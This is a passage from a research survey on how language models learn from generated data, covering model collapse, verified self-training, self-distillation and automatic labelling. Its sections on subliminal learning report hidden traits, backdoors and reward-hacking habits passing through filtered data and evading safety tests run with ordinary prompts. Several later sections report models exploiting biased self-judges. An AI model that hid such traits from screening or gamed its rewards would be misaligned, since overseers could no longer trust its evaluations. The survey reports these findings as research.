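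In this theory, giving generated examples less weight does not remove the limit. The best weight for generated examples approaches zero as data become abundant. This result is less discouraging for pretraining, where developers generate text because real text is scarce.

Dohmatob and colleagues also trained language models on mixtures of existing stories and stories from a 124-million-parameter generator. With moderate amounts of generated text, loss fell more slowly as the training data grew. The team expected loss to plateau eventually, but the language experiment showed only the slowdown. When all the training stories were generated, models with 18 or 24 layers did better than a 12-layer model on smaller datasets but worse above about 30 billion tokens.

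In both sets of language experiments, other language models wrote the "real" stories. The experiments can still show whether a chain of models drifts from its starting data, but not how much human writing contributes.

### Which conditions resemble practice

Definitions of model collapse vary even more widely across the field. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) counts eight, some of which conflict. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), they include error that grows without bound, a loss of variance, a change in how performance scales with data, and content that the real data could not have produced. A model can meet one definition but not another, so readers can learn little from a claim that a method "avoids collapse" unless they know how collapse was measured.

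Complete replacement is the least realistic of the conditions above. Gerstgrasser and colleagues note that Meta's training sets grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for the first Llama model to 2 trillion for Llama 2 and 15 trillion for Llama 3. Accumulation matches this growth more closely, but it leaves out filtering and new human-written text. The theory of strong collapse realistically assumes that the generator makes errors that don't disappear as the dataset grows. But it treats generated data as a fixed, unfiltered source, while developers can choose what to keep. In the experiments by Kang and colleagues, mixtures of web text and rephrased text sped up learning and showed no sign of collapse over a single generation.

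Recent theory also favors keeping some real data. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes error bounds for repeated training that hold only if a non-negligible share of the training data is real. This work does not imply a single safe percentage, because the right share depends on how accurate the generator is and how much real data is available.

Verification can do more than limit the damage, because a check adds information that the generator lacks. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a verified subset of generated data worked much better than unverified data and, in some settings, better than the full human-written dataset. But a verifier can only choose among the outputs it receives, so it can reject a wrong proof but cannot restore a style of proof that the generator has stopped producing. If the check is biased, repeated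 selection also skews the data in the direction of that bias.

There is little evidence about what happens over many generations of large models. The multi-generation language experiments described here used models of at most 125 million parameters. Real developers also train on text from one another's models, and *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that few studies have examined the long-term effects. The strongest evidence for collapse comes from the least realistic setting, but the more realistic settings have not been tested at full scale over many generations.

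### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Generated data can also carry a preference or a bad habit from one model to another. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that this can happen even when the data have no visible connection to the trait. A version of the work appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

In the best-known experiment, a teacher model is prompted to love owls and then continues lists of random numbers. A filter removes any output that contains anything except properly formatted numbers. A student model is fine-tuned on the remaining lists, without the owl prompt. When asked for its favorite animal, the student answers "owl" more often than it did before the fine-tuning.

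The effect occurs mainly between models with the same starting weights. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem about a single small training step that helps explain why. Let θ₀ be the shared starting parameters, and let Δ be a small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any input x, the teacher's output differs from the student's by approximately JΔ, where the matrix J holds the rate at which each part of the output changes with each parameter. If the student takes a gradient step to reduce the squared difference, with learning rate η, its parameters change by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

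Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The student's step therefore cannot point away from the teacher's change, whatever the input. If Δ reduced some loss, such as the loss on statements of love for owls, then training the student to imitate the teacher on number lists also tends to reduce that loss. The argument fails if the two models start from different weights, because their outputs then differ for many reasons unrelated to the trait.

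The overlap can be close to zero, so the theorem does not predict how strong the effect will be. It also covers only one small step toward the teacher's full output, while a real student takes many steps on sampled text. The theorem does not directly apply when the teacher differs from the student only in its prompt, because the teacher's parameters haven't changed.

Later experiments found the effect in more settings but showed that it can be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reproduced it with Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 but not with Llama 3.1. LoRA reduces the compute needed for fine-tuning by freezing a model's weights and training a small correction that is added to them. The correction's rank determines how complex it can be. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64, while very low or high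 ranks weakened the effect. The effect disappeared when the team fine-tuned all the weights.

The system prompt mattered just as much. One student trained under a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. When tested with that prompt, it named the wolf in 97.9% of responses, up from 8.9% before training. When tested with Qwen's usual system prompt, it named the wolf in 0.9%.

That paper's title may be too strong. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) also saw a trait transfer when they trained all the weights of a Gemma model, although in most runs it disappeared later in training. Their students did not learn the trait when trained with plain gradient descent instead of AdamW, a variant of Adam. Cloud and colleagues had found strong effects with OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot tell whether it uses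 LoRA.

Models can pass on more than harmless preferences. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dubiński and others in which students acquired skills, hidden backdoors and a tendency to cheat on tasks. They also cite Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), who found that filtering by content does not reliably stop the transfer. Self-improvement often meets the condition of shared starting weights, for example when a developer fine-tunes a model on outputs from a modified copy of that model. A successor trained from new random weights is less exposed.

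### When clean data strengthens the effect

Adding clean data can either reduce or increase the transmission of a hidden trait from teacher to student. In an earlier experiment that Clarke and colleagues cite, transmission nearly stopped when a quarter of the data came from an unbiased teacher. In their own experiment, Clarke and colleagues instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 number lists for prompts that mentioned the name Michael. A student trained on these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. The team then added 100,000 number lists that the unmodified model had written for other users. A student trained on the combined data answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

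Extra training steps do not explain the result, because a student trained for just as long on the original 5,000 lists still gave no German answers. The clean lists probably have their effect by removing an ambiguity. In the first dataset, the number task and the name always occur together, so the data don't show which one goes with the teacher's behavior. Training tends to connect the behavior with the task, which ordinary questions don't contain. The clean lists contain the same task without the behavior, so only the name predicts the behavior.

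The team expressed this as a regression model in which the student shows a fraction L of the trait:

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

Here nₚ is the number of poisoned examples (those associated with the trait), n꜀ is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the two kinds resemble each other, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to connect the trait with the task and with the name, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 for the poisoned lists alone and 0.76 after adding 100,000 closely matched clean lists. The team chose the constants by hand, so the similarity between 0.76 and the measured 72% is not a test of the model. But the formula correctly implies that unrelated data, with q = 0, cannot produce the effect.

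The same thing happened without a teacher model. The team first trained a student on 600 examples that gave archaic bird names in answer to prompts that again included the name Michael. This student seldom wrote like someone from the 19th century, but after the team added 20,000 examples with modern bird names, it did so in 71.9% of its responses to Michael.

A third experiment used examples of reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the stated criterion of a task without doing what the task intends. Each example had a system prompt that asked for this behavior, which was meant to keep the habit from spreading to other prompts. When students trained only on these examples, at most 6.7% of their responses under that prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When 80% of the training examples were clean, the figure rose to 15.7%. Under an ordinary prompt it stayed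 at 4.5%, so a safety test that used only ordinary prompts would have missed the change.

The language experiments used two small open models and purpose-built datasets, and the team did not test pretraining. In the German experiment, Qwen needed at least about 500 poisoned examples, regardless of how much clean data surrounded them. But the required conditions can occur together by accident, such as when a developer combines outputs from several specialized models. One model's unwanted trait could then become linked to its specialty, with the other models' outputs serving as the clean contrast. Checking each source separately would not reveal the problem.

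Balcells Obeso and colleagues reported in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing source-identifying templates and tags from examples before mixing datasets, but they have not tested whether this works.

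## How does a model learn from its own checked solutions?

Checking a model's answers can turn them into useful training data, even when most of them are wrong. The basic loop has four steps.

1. The model writes several solutions to each problem, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. A verifier checks them, for example by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running a program against tests.
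3. Fine-tuning on the accepted solutions makes solutions like them more probable.
4. The fine-tuned model writes the solutions for the next round, and may solve problems that the earlier model could not.

People usually supply the problems and the reference answers, though models can also invent problems or judge answers themselves.

### STaR and ReST-EM

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe an early version of the loop in *STaR*. They showed GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, ten questions answered with written reasoning. GPT-J then wrote its own reasoning for 9,741 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The team kept the reasoning that led to a right answer, fine-tuned the original GPT-J on it, and used the resulting model to write the reasoning for the next round of training.

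This loop stalls once the model stops solving new problems, because failed attempts add no training examples. To fix this, the team gives the model the right answer and asks for reasoning that leads to it, a step called rationalization. They then leave the hint out of the training example. Accuracy was 36.6% with the ten examples alone, 68.8% after the basic loop and 72.5% with rationalization. A model 30 times larger, fine-tuned to answer without reasoning, scored 73.0%.

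The check covered only the final answer. With five answer choices, a random guess is right a fifth of the time, so some bad reasoning passed the check. More random sampling produced more right answers with wrong reasoning, and the resulting models were worse.

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) applied a similar method, ReST-EM, to Google's larger PaLM 2 models. They sampled 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems and 64 programs for each of 2,342 coding tasks. They kept at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the training data. In a comparison on about 5,000 mathematics questions, training on one model-written solution per question worked better than training on one human-written one.

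Singh and colleagues retrained the original model in every round, so the rounds differ mainly in which model wrote the solutions. When trained on three times the usual number of its own solutions, the original model scored 40.3% on the mathematics test. It scored 41% when trained on solutions from the first-round model and 41.9% on those from the second-round model. The improved models therefore wrote slightly better training data for the original model. But in coding, test accuracy fell in the second round while training accuracy kept rising, which suggests overfitting to the small set of tasks.

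### From filtering to reinforcement learning

Filtered self-training is a special case of reinforcement learning with the loss −(r − b) log p(output | x), where the reward r is 1 for accepted solutions and 0 for rejected ones, and the baseline b is 0. Rejected solutions then have no effect, and accepted ones have the ordinary fine-tuning loss.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards restores the baseline, so rejected solutions also count. It also keeps sampling from the latest model instead of using one fixed dataset for a whole round. In GRPO, the group-based method from DeepSeekMath, attempt i receives the score

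Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

where the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at the same problem. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes the right attempts more probable and the wrong ones less so.

If all eight attempts are right, or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time fails all eight attempts in 92% of groups. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which, within 100 steps, more than half of the batches gave no signal. Useful problems must therefore be neither too easy nor too hard for the current model.

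### Why checking can replace a stronger teacher

Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. For example, multiplying two numbers to confirm a factorization takes much less work than finding the factors. A model can therefore learn from its occasional correct solutions if a checker can identify them.

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 30% of the time. In eight independent attempts it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%. Now suppose a checker accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is

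(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.10) ≈ 0.80

A model that learned to imitate the accepted answers perfectly would go from 30% to 80% correct without a stronger teacher. But if the model had been right only 1% of the time, only 9% of the answers accepted by the same checker would have been correct. Wrongly accepted answers do the most damage on hard problems. A checker that never accepted a wrong answer would give a fully correct set in both cases, although the harder problem would take about 100 attempts per solution.

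Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the improvement from filtering the generation–verification gap:

gap(f, g) = J(f filtered by g) − J(f)

Here f is the model that writes the answers, g is the model that checks them, and J is accuracy. In the example the gap is 50 points. Dividing it by the room for improvement, 70 points, gives a relative gap of 0.72.

The team measured the gap for models that checked their own answers without a reference solution. Each model wrote 128 answers per problem. On mathematics, the smallest models showed a positive gap with almost none of the checking methods. With some methods, the relative gap grew steadily with the computing power used in pretraining. When one model checked another's answers, the gap was larger with a stronger checker and smaller with a stronger writer, whose mistakes are harder to spot.

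On trivia questions, filtering added less than one point at every model size, even for the largest model, which answered 41% correctly. This is probably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognize it either. On small sudoku puzzles, a 72-billion-parameter model was right 8.8% of the time, and filtering added 17 points. Smaller models gained nothing, even though checking a sudoku is simple in principle, which suggests they couldn't carry out the check.

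The gap fell almost to zero after two or three rounds in models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The worked example suggests one reason. If the checker always makes the same decision about the same answer, it would accept the same wrong answers again, so a second round of filtering would remove none of them. Some of the gain was also superficial, since the first round taught two of the models to write answers in the required format.

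*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on labels it had produced itself. The model's average score on mathematics rose from 45.3 to 50.6 by the third round, but further training added little or lowered it.

A model can learn more from a stronger model's checked solutions than from its own, as Singh and colleagues found when they trained the smaller PaLM 2 model on solutions from the larger one.

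### AlphaProof and formal proof

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that Hubert and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, writes proofs in a formal language called Lean. Lean's checker is a nearly perfect verifier because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. A language model translated about a million mathematics problems into about 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one and trained on its successes. Mistranslated statements were still valid practice because AlphaProof could prove or refute them as written.

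For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trained on many variants of the problem itself. An easier variant can give the system a first success to learn from when it can't yet solve the original. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the competition. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and together the two systems reached the level of a silver medal. People had translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took days of computation.

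Lean guarantees that a proof matches the formal statement, but not that the statement means the same as the original problem. Most verifiers have much larger weaknesses. For example, a program can pass its tests and still be wrong. In their survey, Chen and colleagues observe that self-improvement has been strongest with formal verifiers, followed by program execution, learned judges, and finally a model's own confidence. They call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law.

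### The same model as teacher and student

Reinforcement learning usually gives every token of a solution the same score, however good or bad the individual steps were. On-policy self-distillation gives a separate signal for each token. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, one model plays two roles. The student sees only the problem x, while the teacher also sees a reference solution y*. The student writes an attempt ŷ, and at each position n both predict the next token from what the student has written so far. Training minimizes the average over all positions of

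D( p(· | x, y*, ŷ before n) ‖ p(· | x, ŷ before n) )

where D measures how far the teacher's predictions differ from the student's. The teacher writes nothing itself.

For example, a student model differentiating 3x² + 2x − 5 may write "6x +" and then give some probability to 5 as the next token. The teacher is given the solution, 6x + 2, and gives more probability to 2, so the update moves the student toward 2. The student learns from this token even if its attempt as a whole fails.

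Zhao and colleagues compared the method with GRPO on three sets of competition problems. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Qwen3 model | Before training | GRPO, best | Self-distillation, step 100 | Self-distillation, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 37.1 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
| 4 billion parameters | 61.2 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| 8 billion parameters | 61.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

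Self-distillation has a large advantage over GRPO only with the smallest model, and the "best" columns show the highest scores reached during training. Its saving in computation is clearer, since it used one attempt of up to 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight attempts of up to about 16,000 tokens.

A more powerful model wrote the reference solutions, so outside knowledge could still enter even though no other model acts as a teacher during training. Copying these solutions does not by itself explain the gains, because ordinary fine-tuning on them lowered the average score at every model size. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) lists later variants that replace the reference solution with feedback from an environment or with an answer that several of the model's own attempts agree on.

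The teacher's extra information can also harm training. Zhao and colleagues found that the teacher and student often differed more on connecting words than on mathematical tokens, so style dominated the training signal. Performance collapsed unless they limited how much any one token could contribute to that signal. A survey by Chen and colleagues cites later work in which the method consistently failed on models that reason at length. A teacher that has seen the answer writes shorter, more direct text, and students that imitated it reflected less.

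*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) links such losses to fewer expressions of uncertainty. A teacher that knows the answer has little reason to write "let me check that", but a student that doesn't know it may need to. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) tests this more directly by fine-tuning four models on 800 of their own solutions, written without expressions of uncertainty. The strongest model's accuracy on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, fell from 50% to 30%. That is a drop of only six problems, but the other three models' accuracy fell too.

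A model can sometimes improve by training on its own output even when nothing checks that output. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Ruixiang Zhang and others in which a model got better at coding after fine-tuning on programs it had sampled itself. The only selection was that the sampling excluded unlikely tokens.

That exclusion may explain part of the gain. If a model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and sampling excludes the third, the training data contain the other two in proportions of about 0.67 and 0.33. Training on these data makes the model favor its most likely tokens more strongly. This helps when those tokens are right and hurts when they are wrong, so it can't correct a mistake the model makes confidently. It is not yet known how far such gains can go.

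### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training creates abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. Much of the evidence uses pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Training can make a model more reliable on some problems while removing its ability to solve others. Suppose a test has two problems, and before training a model solves one 50% of the time and the other 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 95% of the time and never solves the second. Average pass@1 rises from 26% to 47.5%, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

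*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) reports that models trained with verifiable rewards did better than their base models when given one attempt, but worse when both had many attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly made the model choose solutions it could already produce. Distillation from a stronger model did add new solutions.

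Lucky guesses over many attempts could explain part of this result, but not all of it. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. But Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in coding, where a random program almost never passes the tests.

Another objection is that the training runs were too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Nvidia researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, coding, logic puzzles and other tasks, with measures to keep its output varied. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the starting model had failed on every attempt.

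*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) may reconcile these findings. Over about the first 160 steps of training a 7-billion-parameter model, pass@1 rose while pass@k at the largest k fell sharply. Both then rose slowly. A short run would therefore look like pure narrowing, while a longer one could recover some of the loss. But the later rise shows a new ability only if it goes beyond what the starting model could do.

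The loop's design may also matter. ReST-EM raised pass@k at every k that Singh and colleagues tested, perhaps because they restarted training from the original model in each round and limited the number of solutions per problem. In Song and colleagues' experiments, where models checked their own answers, pass@k fell at large k. The models may have rejected rare correct solutions.

A more detailed reward doesn't necessarily help a model solve new problems. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compares a reward for passing every test with one proportional to the share of tests passed. The proportional reward sped up early learning, but by the end of training, models trained with either reward solved nearly the same tasks. The proportional reward also led to worse pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct) when k was large.

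Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. A language model gives almost every possible text some probability, so in a strict sense no solution is new to it. But if a solution has 1,000 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, the whole solution has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶, which is far too low to find it by sampling. If training raised each token's probability to 0.999, the model would produce the solution 37% of the time. Greater reliability at each step can therefore amount to a new ability in practice.

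In *STaR*, GPT-J initially got less than 1% of two-digit sums right and almost none of the longer ones. Without rationalization, it generally learned sums of each length only after it had learned the shorter ones, and success on the easier problems helped it solve the harder ones.

The dispute also matters for repeated self-training, because each round can learn only from solutions that the current model sometimes finds. A model with higher pass@1 but lower pass@256 is more often right on a single attempt but may be worse at finding training data for the next round.

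### Collapse under a correct reward

Training can also destroy the ability it rewards. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on competitive programming with a reward of 1 for correct programs and 0 for others. The success rate rose from 25% to 81% in 50 steps, then fell to almost zero by step 200. The model exploiting a flawed test can't explain the fall, because that would have kept the reward high.

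That run used a single random seed, but a similar rise and fall appeared across several seeds in chains of ten short runs, with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. Lin argues that training first strengthens useful behavior and then narrows the model around a few brittle patterns. Penalties for moving too far from earlier parameters did not prevent it. Recovery may be difficult because a model that fails every attempt gets no reward to learn from.

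Collapse can happen even faster when successes are rare. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained to repair real software bugs and rewarded only when the tests passed. Within 30 steps its entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, fell from 0.42 to 0.03. The run used GRPO without the usual additions that preserve variety.

In *Beyond Binary* (2026), two methods that rewarded programs based on the results of running them kept improving, while a run with a learned reward model collapsed after about 190 steps. A correct reward removes one cause of collapse, but the result still depends on the update rule and on when training stops.

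In Lin's experiments with the larger model, the basic method averaged 11.8% at the end of ten runs. Stopping each run soon after its expected peak raised that average to 22.2%. GRPO averaged 20.7%, but still lost about 17 points between the peak and the end of each run. Combining GRPO with early stopping gave better results in two of three chains, but the third collapsed in its final run.

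## How far can models label data without people?

In automatic labelling, a model supplies the target, or label, of a training example, such as the outline of an object in a photograph, the better of two answers, or the solution to a problem. In the few fields that have proof checkers or software tests, these tools make labels easy to produce and mostly reliable. In other fields, the label has to come from a judge or from the model being trained.

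The simplest automatic label is a pseudo-label. A model predicts the target for an unlabelled input, and training treats that prediction as correct. Training on pseudo-labels alone mostly makes the model more confident in what it already predicted, so useful methods add a filter, a vote, a second model or some human correction.

The *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* survey describes how the FineWeb-Edu pretraining corpus was built with model-generated labels. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model graded the educational value of web pages, and a classifier trained on those grades filtered a much larger collection. Training on the filtered pages improved results on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by 12% over training on unfiltered pages.

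### Segment Anything as a data engine

In a data engine, a model proposes labels, people correct some of them, and the model trains on the result before proposing more. Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM) draws masks, which mark the pixels belonging to an object. The web contains few ready-made masks, so Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (*Segment Anything*, 2023) had the model help produce its training data in three stages.

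| Stage | Who drew the masks | New masks | Human time per mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted | Annotators clicked on objects, SAM drew the outlines, and annotators refined them | 4.3 million | Fell from 34 to 14 seconds |
| Semi-automatic | The system filled in confident masks, and annotators added the objects it had missed | 5.9 million | 34 seconds for each added mask |
| Automatic | SAM alone, prompted with a grid of 32 × 32 points on each image | 1.1 billion | None |

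The team retrained SAM six times in the assisted stage and five times in the semi-automatic one. Better training data explain only part of the early gain in labeling speed, because the team also enlarged the network during that period. The time per mask then rose again because the objects left for people were harder to label.

In the automatic stage, filters replaced the annotators. They kept a mask if SAM rated it accurate and it hardly changed when the threshold for including a pixel moved slightly. Filters like these can remove low-confidence masks, but they can't catch errors that SAM makes with high confidence.

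SAM 3 (Carion, Gustafson et al., 2025) finds every object that matches a phrase such as "yellow school bus". Labels for this task are harder to make because missing a single bus makes the label wrong. One model proposes phrases and another draws the masks. The masks are then checked for quality and for missing objects. People redraw whatever fails the check for missing objects.

People did all the checking for the first 4.3 million pairs of images and phrases. Meta then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 on the human accept and reject decisions to do both checks. The resulting models, which Meta calls "AI verifiers", are judges rather than verifiers because their ratings aren't guaranteed to be correct. The next two phases added 122 million and 19.5 million pairs. A separate dataset of 1.4 billion masks involved no human annotators.

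Carion and colleagues timed the work on food and drink, a subject they had kept out of the models' training. Annotators averaged 90 seconds per pair when they drew every mask themselves, 50 seconds when they checked and corrected SAM 3's proposals, and 23 seconds when the judges did the checking.

About three quarters of that last saving came from pairs whose phrase matched nothing in the image. These made up 88.5% of all pairs, and the time spent on each fell from 30 seconds to 6. When the object was present, a pair took 152 seconds, down from 207, because people still had to correct masks by hand. In video, starting from the model's proposals made annotators 40% slower, although they found 9% more objects.

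SAM 3's raw pseudo-labels for the food and drink images improved it only a little when used for training. Labels that the judges had filtered worked almost as well as labels that people had checked and corrected, and caught up as the amount of data grew. This required mixing in high-quality data on other subjects, much of it made with human help.

The judges can help because they can recognize mistakes that SAM 3 makes. On the main benchmark in one experiment, SAM 3 alone scored 54.0, SAM 3 with both judges scored 62.3, and people scored 72.8. The combined system can therefore produce better labels than SAM 3 alone, and SAM 3 can learn from them. But the judges were trained on human decisions, and the check for missing objects needed some new human labels whenever the engine moved to a new domain.

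### Preferences from AI feedback

An open-ended answer has no outline to trace and often no single correct version. Developers therefore began by asking people which of two answers was better. A reward model learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score r, with

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers with high scores.

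Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in 2022, replaced some of the human choices. A model criticized and revised its own answers according to a list of principles, then trained on the revisions. Next, a model used the principles to choose between pairs of answers, and those choices helped train the reward model. People still wrote the principles and compared answers for helpfulness.

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by Yuan and colleagues, went further by using one model as both writer and judge. The model wrote several answers to each prompt and scored them. It then trained on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers using direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more probable without a separate reward model. The updated model did the judging in the next round, so better judgment could in principle lead to better training data. But models trained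 this way also learn to exploit their own judges, according to Chen and colleagues' survey of 1,250 papers.

Such a loop can exploit known biases in the judge. In their audit of self-improvement studies, Chen and colleagues cite evidence that language-model judges favor longer answers and their own output, and that the order of two answers affects which one they choose. Showing the judge each pair in both orders can reveal an order effect, but it doesn't address a preference for length.

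Optimizing against a biased judge can eventually make answers worse. Suppose answers improve with length up to 300 words and then get worse, while the judge always scores longer answers higher. Training first raises both quality and score, but past 300 words the score keeps rising as quality falls. Researchers call this overoptimization. The same audit cites experiments in which continued training against a reward model lowered the quality that the reward model was supposed to measure.

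Quality can also stop improving. The audit describes a self-play study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its outputs, which looked like progress, but accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same.

### When voting helps

Several judgments can be better than one. If three independent judges are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, their majority is right with probability

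0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

With enough independent judges, this figure approaches 100%. Judges that always make the same mistakes gain nothing, and their majority stays at 80%.

Real judges usually fall between these extremes. Suppose one question in ten misleads all of them, and on the rest each is right 89% of the time, independently of the others. Each judge is still right about 80% of the time overall, but a majority of three is now right 87% of the time, and adding judges cannot raise this above 90%. Voting also lowers accuracy if the judges are usually wrong. If three independent judges are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35% of the time.

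Many answers from one model resemble such a panel. Random sampling makes them differ, but they all come from the same parameters, so taking more samples only gives a more reliable estimate of the model's most common answer.

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless used such votes as a reward. Its method, test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model on test questions without their answers. The model writes 64 solutions to each question, and the most common final answer becomes the label. Each solution earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the label and 0 otherwise, and GRPO uses these rewards to update the model.

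| Accuracy in percent | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before | After | Llama 3.1 8B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 12.9 | 40.2 | 4.6 | 10.0 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 35.6 | 68.1 | 23.3 | 32.3 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 46.7 | 83.4 | 48.6 | 63.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.1 | 27.7 | 30.8 | 34.1 |
| Average | 31.1 | 54.9 | 26.8 | 35.0 |

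On MATH-500, the Qwen model did nearly as well as one trained on the correct answers to the same test questions. It also scored higher on single attempts than the original model did by majority vote, so it had learned to do more than repeat its original votes. Training on one benchmark also raised scores on the other benchmarks.

Some of the gain probably came from learning to finish and present answers. A smaller Qwen model initially solved only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems, barely more than the 22.3% it solved of the hardest. After training, it solved 71.2% of the easiest, and its solutions to them shrank from about 2,300 tokens to 620. Its score on the hardest problems rose by only 17 percentage points.

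### Why wrong votes can still teach

On AIME, the majority answer was initially right for only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to how scattered the wrong answers were. If all ten attempts at a problem are wrong and only two agree, their shared answer becomes the label. Those two attempts are wrongly rewarded, but the other eight correctly earn nothing, so 80% of the rewards are right.

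Under GRPO, the two agreeing attempts each score +2 and the other eight each score −0.5, so training most strongly reinforces a wrong answer. High reward accuracy on such a problem therefore cannot explain how the model gets better at solving it.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) gives a better explanation by looking at whole batches. One update combines the gradients from hundreds of problems, and a problem's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. The effect of the errors depends on whether they push in a common direction. If B problems push in unrelated directions, the combined push grows with √B, while a shared push grows with B. Going from one problem to 256 therefore multiplies the push from unrelated errors by 16 and the push from the shared useful signal by 256.

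Random errors are a simple case. If each reward r of 0 or 1 flips with probability ε, its expected value becomes

(1 − ε)r + ε(1 − r) = ε + (1 − 2ε)r

GRPO subtracts the group average, which removes the constant ε. The expected update keeps its direction but is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. With 20% of the rewards flipped (ε = 0.2), the expected update is 60% as large as it would be with correct rewards.

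The team tested this by computing the updates that different rewards would produce from the same responses by a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. In the table, 1 means the expected update points in the same direction as an update based on the correct answers, and a negative number means it points away from that direction. Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1.

| Reward | Share of rewards that are wrong | Agreement in direction |
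|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Correct answers, with random flips | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Correct answers, with flips that favor short responses | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| The same, with more flips | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| An existing reward model | Not applicable | 0.98 |
| Response length alone | Not applicable | −0.42 |

The two sets of flips at 20.4% contain the same number of errors, but only the errors that follow a shared rule ruin the update. The reward model comes close to the right direction, but this comparison covers only the model's starting parameters. The reward model's small bias is the same on every problem, so a larger batch would not remove it.

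Experiments confirmed that training on votes is useful but not equivalent to training on correct answers. After 20 steps, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on votes had gained 23.7 points on single attempts at MATH-500, almost as much as the 26.2 points gained by a model trained on correct answers. When the majority of 64 answers was scored instead, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with correct answers. Training on votes mostly taught the model to give its usual majority answer on the first try, and did much less to make that answer correct. These were short runs with one model, and Wilson and colleagues note that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

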